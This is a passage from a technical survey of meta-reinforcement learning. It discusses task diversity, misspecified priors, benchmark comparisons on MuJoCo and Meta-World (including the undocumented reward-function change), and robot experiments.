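They tested this on the semicircle, using 50 new goals and 15 training runs. With 20 or 30 training tasks, adding imagined tasks gave a modest improvement. With 40, ordinary variBAD was already close to optimal, and with 10, both versions failed. Imagined tasks can fill small gaps between real ones, but only if the decoder can roughly model the tasks that belong there.

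Another way to create an imagined task is to average the z vectors of real tasks. Averaging did worse on the semicircle, possibly because the average of two goals on a curve lies off the curve. An earlier method, LDM, used such mixtures to prepare agents for out-of-distribution tasks. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) develops the idea further and reports better results on unfamiliar tasks in simulated movement and robot-arm problems. PLATO, which pushes z beyond the training range, has a similar aim.

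### From memorised tasks to general adaptation

An agent that adapts within a trial may only be recognising a task it was trained on. Suppose a network learns to predict coin tosses from just two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. If a new coin then lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the network predicts heads with a probability of about 0.8, because the tosses fit the 80% coin far better than the 20% coin. A network trained on coins of every bias would predict about 0.6, because it has learned to estimate a coin's bias from the tosses instead of choosing between two known coins.

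*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports this shift across several kinds of prediction problem. As the number of training tasks rises, transformers stop behaving like the first network and start behaving like the second. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows the change during training in a simplified model. With 10 training tasks, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100, both errors fell, so a low training error alone does not show that a model can adapt to new tasks.

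The range of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Each task was defined by a direction in space, and the directions lay within an angle that varied between models from 15° to 180°. Models trained on a narrow range did badly outside it, even with many tasks. Models trained on a few tasks spread over a wide range did badly even within that range, because the tasks were too far apart.

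*Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) found similar results for world models, which are networks that predict what an environment will do next. It used simulated carts that balance a pole. Models trained on one or four carts could predict only the carts they had seen, and longer training on four carts made generalisation worse. Training on 16 carts from two ranges of settings worked about as well as training on about 8,000 from one range, and training on 8,000 from both ranges worked much better than either.

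These four experiments involve prediction, so the learner's actions don't affect the data it gets. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from RL. In the paper's grid world, Banyan, an agent combines objects to produce a goal object. It sees the whole grid and the goal, but not the recipe. The researchers can separately vary the wall layout, the objects in a recipe and the recipe's structure, which gives billions of possible tasks.

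Agents trained on one set of tasks and then switched to new layouts, objects or recipe structures. The more varied the training tasks, the less their success rate dropped. In another environment, where the agent pushes objects by bumping into them, the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points with one training task to about 50 with 1,000. However, the rules for combining objects never changed, so the agents could store them in their weights. The result shows that the agents reused knowledge in new combinations, not that they discovered new rules within a trial.

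Some researchers generate the tasks at random. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), OmniRL trains a transformer on a vast set of MDPs with random transitions and rewards, but handles only discrete states and actions. ICR-RL uses no RL training tasks. It turns RL into a series of regression problems and gives them to a general-purpose prediction model that was not trained on any RL trajectories.

### When the prior is wrong

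Extra training tasks may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the test environment, according to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its error bound has one term that shrinks as the number of training tasks increases and another that measures the mismatch between training and test environments. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on classifying time series, where accuracy depended more on how similar the training tasks were to the test tasks than on how diverse the training tasks were.

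How much does a mismatch cost? Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied agents that start a bandit problem with the wrong prior, meaning the wrong belief about which tasks are likely. They measure the error ε by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of tasks. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, posterior sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

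2 · H² · ε

compared with posterior sampling with the right one, where H is the number of choices in a trial. (H elsewhere stands for the number of episodes, but here each episode is one choice.) With ten choices and an error of 0.01, that is at most 2 out of a possible 10.

The bound includes H² because at each of the H steps the wrong prior adds a chance of at most about 2ε that the agent acts differently, and one different action can affect the reward for the rest of the trial. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss grows this fast, so no general bound can be tighter by more than a constant factor.

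The Bayes-optimal policy for a wrong prior is less sensitive to the error. Rimon and colleagues prove that it loses at most 4 · H · ε in the same units, which is 0.4 in this example. This policy is optimal for a distribution close to the real one, so its return on the real one must be close to optimal. Posterior sampling doesn't maximise the return under either prior, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

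Both bounds are useful only for small errors. If an agent expects the reward behind door 1 in 90% of trials when all four doors are equally likely, its error is 0.65, and both bounds exceed the total reward available. But its actual loss is modest. With the sign available, it opens door 1 first and earns an average of 2.5 instead of 3. In a very long trial, it would recover almost completely, because its prior gives every door a nonzero probability. If the prior gave a door zero probability, Bayes' rule could never raise it.

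An agent can also learn the prior from earlier tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on six-armed bandits with ten choices per task, in which the arms formed two groups with related rewards. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, an agent that had learned both the average rewards and the relationships between arms did nearly as well as one given the correct prior. An agent that learned only the averages levelled off well below that. However, the number of tasks their method needs grows with the fourth power of the number of arms when it must learn the relationships, compared with the square when they are known.

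### Do gradient methods keep improving on unfamiliar tasks?

A learning algorithm is called consistent if, with unlimited data, it finds the best solution to any task. Researchers usually count MAML as consistent because it adapts to a new task with policy-gradient steps. They usually don't count RL² or variBAD, which adapt without such steps. METTA's gradient steps change only its memory, so the argument for MAML doesn't apply to it.

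Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. In one problem, goals lay on a circle around the agent. The agent trained on goals in one quarter of the circle and then had to reach a goal in another. In other problems, a half-cheetah had to run at speeds outside its training range or as fast as possible in one direction. The researchers also tested versions of RL² and variBAD that kept updating all their weights in the new task. They scored each agent by

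(return after adapting − return of an untrained agent) / (return after training from scratch − return of an untrained agent)

so 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained from scratch on the new task, and 0 means that it did no better than an untrained one.

| Method | Navigation | Navigation, sparse rewards | Cheetah, new speeds | Cheetah, speed to direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
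| RL² | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| RL², fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| VariBAD | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| VariBAD, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Among the standard versions, only MAML usually adapts, as is commonly claimed. But fine-tuning removes most of the difference, and fine-tuned variBAD matched or beat MAML on all four problems. A designer therefore doesn't need MAML to get an agent that can keep learning.

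MAML's failure with sparse rewards shows that the theoretical property guarantees little. The agent kept searching in the direction where it had found goals during training and never received a reward, so its gradient stayed at exactly zero. Fine-tuned variBAD did somewhat better, apparently by accident. Updating its encoder and value estimates changed its behaviour even without a reward, which sometimes led it in the right direction.

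The claim that agents keep improving also depends on the training budget. Agents had 2 million steps, or 20,000 episodes, to adapt to each new navigation task with dense rewards. Meta-training slowed the memory-based agents down on most of these tasks, since after fine-tuning they took longer to reach their best performance than agents trained from scratch. On the half-cheetah, adaptation was generally faster than starting from scratch if the new speed was closer to the training speed than to zero. An agent trained at a speed of about 1.5 would be expected to save time at 2.5, but not when running backwards at 1.5.

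Xiong and colleagues also let agents continue meta-training on many tasks from the new distribution, as a self-driving car might when moved to another country. RL² and variBAD then scored 0.71 and 0.79 on sparse navigation, relative to meta-training there from scratch, while MAML scored −0.02. The main practical difficulty is knowing when to start. Constantly updating the weights slightly reduced performance on some familiar tasks, so an agent would ideally update them only after detecting that a task is unfamiliar. All these scores are averages over three training runs.

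### Diversity can slow later learning

If the world keeps changing, the agent has to keep updating its weights. Seth and colleagues trained Banyan agents on ten task distributions in turn, varying the number of layouts and recipe structures together. With 16 of each, the success rate at the end of training on a distribution rose from 0.69 for the first to 0.94 for the last. With 256 of each, it stalled at about 0.8, even though the agents lost almost no performance at each switch.

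Yet those agents kept improving at the first distribution, from 0.77 to 0.93, without practising it again. Seth and colleagues suggest that the agents kept getting better at what all the tasks had in common but stopped learning the details of each new set. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continual learning didn't solve the problem. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulation with millions of generated tasks. Most of these experiments used three training runs, and the researchers didn't test combinations of remedies. Still, the results suggest that an agent trained on very diverse tasks may not be easy to fine-tune.

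### How automatic curricula choose tasks

When there are billions of possible tasks, an automatic curriculum can repeatedly choose which ones the agent practises, based on its current performance. AdA's curriculum, for example, favoured tasks on which the agent's performance seemed furthest below the best possible.

Testing the agent on every candidate task would take too long. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes a loop that predicts performance instead. Each task has an identifier, such as a robot's mass and target speed. The system selects a batch of tasks, runs the current policy on them and adds the results to a history, which it uses to predict which tasks to select next. The same loop can choose prompts for training language models.

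Curricula can also create environments rather than select them. The tutorial reports that replacing LPG's hand-designed training environments with automatically designed ones made the learned rule generalise better. Other methods use a learned model of the environment to search for tasks the agent does badly on, and train the agent to improve its worst results.

The choice of training tasks changes the prior that the agent learns. Suppose there is no sign and the reward is behind door 1 in 90% of real trials. An agent that opens door 1 first earns 3.8 on average over four episodes, but 2 on average when the reward is elsewhere. A curriculum that always picks the tasks with the lowest returns would keep placing the reward behind whichever door the agent opens last, until the agent learned to search in random order. The agent would then earn 2.5 on average wherever the reward was, which is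 1.3 less than before overall but 0.5 more when the reward isn't behind door 1. This is a poor tradeoff if the real trials keep to the 90% pattern, but a more reasonable one if the designer isn't sure that they will.

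## How the methods compare in experiments

The choice of test tasks affects the results as much as the choice of training tasks does. Most comparisons between meta-RL methods use a handful of benchmarks, which differ in what the agent must learn about a new task and how hard that is to learn.

### Locomotion and navigation

The oldest benchmarks use simulated robots in MuJoCo or a point moving on a plane. The tasks differ in one or two numbers, such as a target speed or the position of a goal, and the test tasks are usually new values from the same range. When the only two tasks are moving forwards and moving backwards, the agent is tested on the same tasks it trained on.

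In most versions the agent gets an informative reward at every step, which can reveal the task almost at once. Suppose the reward is minus the absolute difference between the half-cheetah's speed and its target. At a speed of 1, a reward of −0.5 means that the target is either 0.5 or 1.5. If the robot speeds up to 1.2 and the reward rises to −0.3, the target must be 1.5. The agent has identified the target in two steps without having to give up any reward. Such problems test whether an agent can use evidence while moving a body that is hard to control, but they are a poor test of deliberate exploration.

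Sparse rewards make exploration important. *METTA* trains an agent on 100 combinations of start and goal in a sparse-reward maze and tests it on 24 others. The goal is at least 10 steps from the start.

### Meta-World

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-World* for a broader benchmark, because an agent that has only practised running at different speeds has little chance of quickly learning to open a door. Their benchmark has 50 kinds of task for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing a puck, and the positions of objects and goals vary within each kind. All 50 share the same 39 inputs and four controls, three that move the gripper and one that opens or closes it.

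| Benchmark | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One kind of task, 50 sets of positions | The same kind, 50 new sets of positions |
| ML10 | Ten kinds | Door-close, drawer-open, lever-pull, shelf-place, sweep-into |
| ML45 | 45 kinds | Bin-picking, box-close, hand-insert, door-lock, door-unlock |

ML1 hides the goal's position, so the agent has to infer it from rewards, much as in the locomotion problems. ML10 and ML45 are much harder because recognising a held-out task isn't enough if the agent has never learned the movement it requires. Yu and colleagues chose training tasks that resemble the held-out ones, but *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) points out that drawer-open and lever-pull both require pulling a handle along its joint, which none of ML10's ten training tasks involves.

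There are five held-out kinds of task, so solving one more of them raises a method's score by 20 percentage points. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* reports that an episode counts as a success if the agent meets the goal condition at any moment. An agent could therefore succeed at reaching by sweeping its gripper across the table, without ever stopping at the goal.

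### Alchemy and XLand-MiniGrid

Two other benchmarks hide rules as well as goals. One is *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), in which the agent dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. The hidden "chemistry" that determines each potion's effect changes from trial to trial, and the test uses new chemistries from the same generator. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes *Alchemy* as a test of causal reasoning and exploration. Two strong RL agents did about as well on *Alchemy* as a simple strategy that used potions at random, and far worse than an ideal Bayesian learner.

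*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a fast grid-world version of XLand, the 3D world in which AdA trained. It supplies millions of tasks with different goals and rules for combining objects. Researchers can split the tasks at random to test agents on new combinations of familiar parts, or hold out whole types of goal to test them on less familiar tasks. Most comparisons across the main families of methods still use MuJoCo and Meta-World.

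### The original Meta-World scores

In the first ML1 tests, RL² succeeded in 45% of reaching tasks, 87% of pushing tasks and 24% of pick-and-place tasks after ten episodes. MAML scored 48%, 74% and 12%, and PEARL 38%, 71% and 28%. The results on ML10 and ML45 were worse.

| Method | ML10, training | ML10, held-out | ML45, training | ML45, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
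| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| PEARL | 43% | 0% | 11% | 30% |

RL² did best on the training tasks, but MAML did best on the held-out tasks of ML10 and PEARL on those of ML45. No method succeeded more than half the time, even on the training tasks. The low held-out scores therefore reflect trouble both learning many tasks at once and adapting to new ones.

### One benchmark with two reward functions

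These scores are now mainly of historical interest, partly because Meta-World changed. McLean and colleagues found that its maintainers had replaced the original reward functions, V1, with a new set, V2, without documenting the change. In the pick-and-place task, the reward per step ranges from just below zero to about 1,200 under V1, but only from 0 to 10 under V2. Researchers then compared scores from one version with published scores from the other.

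The clearest example of how rewards affect a comparison comes from multi-task RL, where the agent knows which task it faces. On a set of ten tasks, MOORE had a published score of 88.7% and an older method, Soft Modularization, had 71.8%. MOORE appeared to be about 17 points better, but its score came from the V2 version of the rewards and Soft Modularization's came from V1. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods on V2, MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%. A third method, PaCo, scored 26.2% with one version of the rewards and 73.6% with the other.

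They also ran MAML and RL² ten times each on ML10 and ML45, allowing ten episodes of adaptation. MAML did equally well with the V1 and V2 rewards, and RL² with V2 did not differ significantly from MAML. RL² did much worse with V1, roughly matching its original published result. This is probably because RL² takes the reward as an input, so V1's huge values go straight into the network. MAML's policy never receives the reward, and MAML refits its baseline to every batch, which keeps the updates to a reasonable size. MAML's earlier lead over RL² on ML10 may therefore have come more from the scale of the rewards than from how the two methods adapt.

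McLean and colleagues added a set of 25 training tasks, ML25, and found that MAML scored about the same on held-out tasks whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 kinds of task. They suggest that future benchmarks should include test tasks that differ from the training tasks more than in ML1, which has only small variations, but less than in ML10, which tests on new kinds of task. Their new release lets users choose either reward version, and they urge researchers to report which one they used and to run their own baselines instead of copying published numbers.

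### Recent scores

ML1 is close to solved. In 2020, variBAD reached every goal in the reaching and pushing tasks in its first episode, but the best result on pick-and-place at the time was HyperX's 44.5% success rate. In 2026, Grigsby and colleagues reported that MetaBFM succeeded almost every time on six ML1 tasks.

METTA has the highest recent success rate on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45 among agents that learn from rewards, at over 50%. It beat RL², MAML, PEARL, variBAD and three transformer agents by up to 40 points. Without its episode summaries, its success rate on ML10's held-out tasks fell to about 30%. But the agents in these tests could see the goal's coordinates, which Meta-World+ hides from meta-RL agents. Positions could also change between episodes of a trial, so only the kind of task stayed the same. All the methods used the same protocol and number of training steps,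 but the baselines ran with their default settings, which may have suited some better than others.

*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) presents a task-inference method called GLiBRL. A network turns each transition into a set of features, and Bayesian linear regression on those features predicts rewards and next states. This gives an exact belief over the regression weights, whereas variBAD has to approximate its belief. Of the eight methods compared on ML10 and ML45, GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate. The paper also ranks seven of the methods on each held-out task throughout training, and the table shows their average ranks (lower is better). TrMRL, ECET and AMAGO are transformers.

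| Method | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| GLiBRL | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| ECET | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| RL² | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| TrMRL | 3.32 | 3.72 |
| AMAGO | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | 3.94 | 3.83 |

MAML, the oldest gradient-based method, comes first on ML10 and second on ML45. A method can lead on overall success by doing very well on one or two tasks, but it needs steady results across all five to get a good average rank. Some tasks hardly separate the methods. In bin-picking, six of the seven had the same average rank, which would happen if none of the six ever succeeded. You and Kurniawati made sure that all the scores used V2 rewards, but they took the transformers' scores from an earlier paper, a practice McLean and colleagues warn against.

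Results for the same algorithm can differ widely between papers. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports that MAML succeeded in only 13.2% of attempts at the held-out tasks, compared with 36% in the original report. A gap of 20 points between two methods in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better. MAML succeeded in 42% of attempts at door-close, having learned to open doors in training, 20% at sweep-into, 4% at drawer-open and 0% at the other two tasks. Its held-out performance fell later in training as the agent specialised in the training tasks. MetaBFM, which failed on ML45's held-out tasks, did about as well as a standard meta-RL agent on the 45 training tasks.

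Some of the highest recent scores come from imitation learning. The method in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reached 56.8% on ML10 and 37.5% on ML45 after fine-tuning on the new tasks, compared with 48.9% and 37.5% for its strongest competitors. The model in *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* uses a single demonstration and gets object states from the simulator. One version averaged 59.3% on ML10's held-out tasks in one layout and 34.0% in another. These scores should be compared separately from meta-RL results because a demonstration contains the movement that a meta-RL agent would have to discover by trial and error.

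### The case for simpler methods

Several studies suggest that many of the specialised components in meta-RL are unnecessary. In *Meta-Q-Learning* (2020), Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues gave an ordinary off-policy algorithm a context vector, which a recurrent network computed from recent transitions, and trained it to maximise the average return across tasks. This agent was competitive on the MuJoCo problems used to test PEARL, though it used no explicit belief or posterior sampling. Their full method also continues training on the new task, reusing stored transitions from old tasks and giving more weight to those that resemble transitions from the new task.

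In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) tuned a recurrent off-policy agent for 21 environments from papers on six specialised methods, including meta-RL problems used for variBAD. The agent learned faster and ended with better performance than the specialised methods in 18 of the 21. Separate recurrent networks for the actor and the critic, the choice of RL algorithm and the length of history used in training were all important. Beck, Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that recurrent hypernetworks, which generate the policy's weights from the agent's memory, did best of all the methods they evaluated, including task-inference methods.

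These results also cast doubt on some claims about training efficiency. Rakelly and colleagues failed to train a recurrent agent off-policy, and You and Kurniawati cite that failure to explain why RL², variBAD and TrMRL cannot easily use the off-policy algorithm SAC. In their locomotion tests, those three methods trained on-policy for 10 million steps, while GLiBRL and PEARL trained off-policy for 1 million. GLiBRL matched or beat the three on-policy methods with a tenth of the data, but part of that advantage probably comes from SAC. GLiBRL also achieved up to 1.8 times PEARL's return, which is better evidence for its way of inferring the task because both methods used SAC and the same number of steps.

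In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) compared meta-RL with multi-task pretraining, where an agent learns all the training tasks and is then fine-tuned on the new one. They used three benchmarks with image inputs: the Procgen and Atari video games, and RLBench's robot-arm tasks. The test tasks were entirely new games or manipulation tasks, not variations on the training tasks. Multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning did as well as meta-RL or better. It is also simpler and usually needs less computation, so they recommend it as a standard baseline.

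One reply is that the test tasks had too little in common. Yu and colleagues had already criticised Atari for this, because the games differ so much in appearance, controls and aims that training on several can make an agent worse at each. A fast inner loop can only exploit structure that the tasks share. The result is therefore weaker evidence about narrow task distributions, but it still counts against the hope that meta-RL would work on broad ones.

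Fine-tuning also needs time in the new task. In Xiong and colleagues' navigation tests, agents had 20,000 episodes to adapt. A robot that must avoid a hot stove after touching it once can't learn that way. A fair comparison would give fine-tuning and meta-RL the same small number of episodes.

The most important reply is that few tasks in the standard benchmarks require an agent to give up reward for information, so a recurrent agent can do very well on them without learning to explore. The methods differ much more on tasks that do require this, such as HyperX's harder half-cheetah problem and DREAM's task with a sign behind a barrier, where variBAD and other standard methods earned almost nothing. Multi-task pretraining is particularly weak here because an agent that knows the right door throughout training has no reason to learn to read the sign beside it.

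However, the researchers who developed HyperX and DREAM also designed these tests, and neither study included a recurrent agent as carefully tuned as Ni and colleagues'. Better tuning could narrow the gap, though it wouldn't remove the chicken-and-egg problem of learning to explore. On current evidence, the case for special training methods is much stronger for exploration than for inferring an obvious task.

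### The main families side by side

The table combines results from several studies, so differences between rows are only a rough guide. The training figures for RL², PEARL and variBAD are You and Kurniawati's budgets for locomotion. The scores for unfamiliar tasks come from Xiong and colleagues unless the entry names another test. Their scale runs from 0 (an untrained agent) to 1 (an agent trained from scratch on the new task).

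| Family | Episodes needed to adapt | Training data | Task labels | Exploration | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps (MAML) | 20 per step on half-cheetah | Still a negative return on half-cheetah direction after 10 million steps | None | Never found the goal in sparse navigation | 0.80 to 0.99 with dense rewards, 0 with sparse |
| Recurrent memory (RL²) | Adapts within the first on MuJoCo | 10 million steps | None | Nearly Bayes-optimal in a small grid | −0.49 to 0.22, or 0.42 to 0.80 with fine-tuning |
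| Transformers | AdA improved for about 13 | 100 billion steps for AdA | None when training on the return; optimal actions for DPT | METTA's TrMRL baseline covered 33% of a sparse maze | AMAGO ranked sixth of seven on ML10's held-out tasks |
| Inference with sampling (PEARL) | Does well from the third on MuJoCo | 1 million steps | Only which transitions share a task | Began adapting after about five episodes on a sparse semicircle | 0% on ML10 and 30% on ML45 in the original tests |
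| Inference with a full belief (variBAD) | Adapts within the first on MuJoCo | 10 million steps | None | Bayes-optimal in 4 of 20 runs in a small grid | −0.20 to 0.27, or 0.29 to 0.99 with fine-tuning |
| Separate exploration (DREAM) | One exploration episode | 1 million steps in grid worlds | An identifier for each training task | Optimal in both grid worlds | Nearly optimal on one new kitchen arrangement, with 63 others in training |

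No family of methods is best on every measure. PEARL is a reasonable choice when training data are scarce and a few poor episodes are acceptable, and RL² or variBAD when the agent must perform well from the first episode. DREAM suits tasks with hidden but useful information, provided the designer can label the training tasks and allow an exploration episode whose rewards don't count. For an unfamiliar task with frequent rewards, any of the first three designs tested by Xiong and colleagues can work, but RL² and variBAD need to keep updating their weights.

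### Physical robots

Experiments on physical robots test whether adaptation still works with imperfect sensors, wear and differences between simulation and reality. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues trained a small six-legged robot on carpet, styrofoam and turf. The robot used its most recent movements to update a model of its own dynamics and planned its next actions with that model. It followed paths more accurately than non-adaptive versions when it lost a leg, climbed a slope or pulled a load.

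Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks*, trained PEARL on a family of simulated insertion tasks and then transferred it to a real robot arm. The arm learned difficult insertions in fewer than 20 real attempts. Most of the trial and error took place in simulation, where a failed insertion can't damage anything.

*LocoFormer* (2025) applies the approach of RL² and AdA to walking and wheeled robots. It uses RL to train a transformer on many different randomly generated simulated bodies, with a context long enough to span several episodes. The same policy then controlled different physical robots and coped with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases, a robot fell in its early episodes and used that experience to move better in later ones, which is direct evidence of learning within a trial.

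Among the 2026 work, *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* includes trials on a physical robot, but its method learns from demonstrations. The main results for METTA, MetaBFM and Meng and colleagues' ReMAP come from simulation. The robot studies show that fast adaptation can work on hardware, but they use different machines, tasks and measures of success. A designer choosing between PEARL and a recurrent agent for a real robot still has to rely mostly on comparisons made in simulation.
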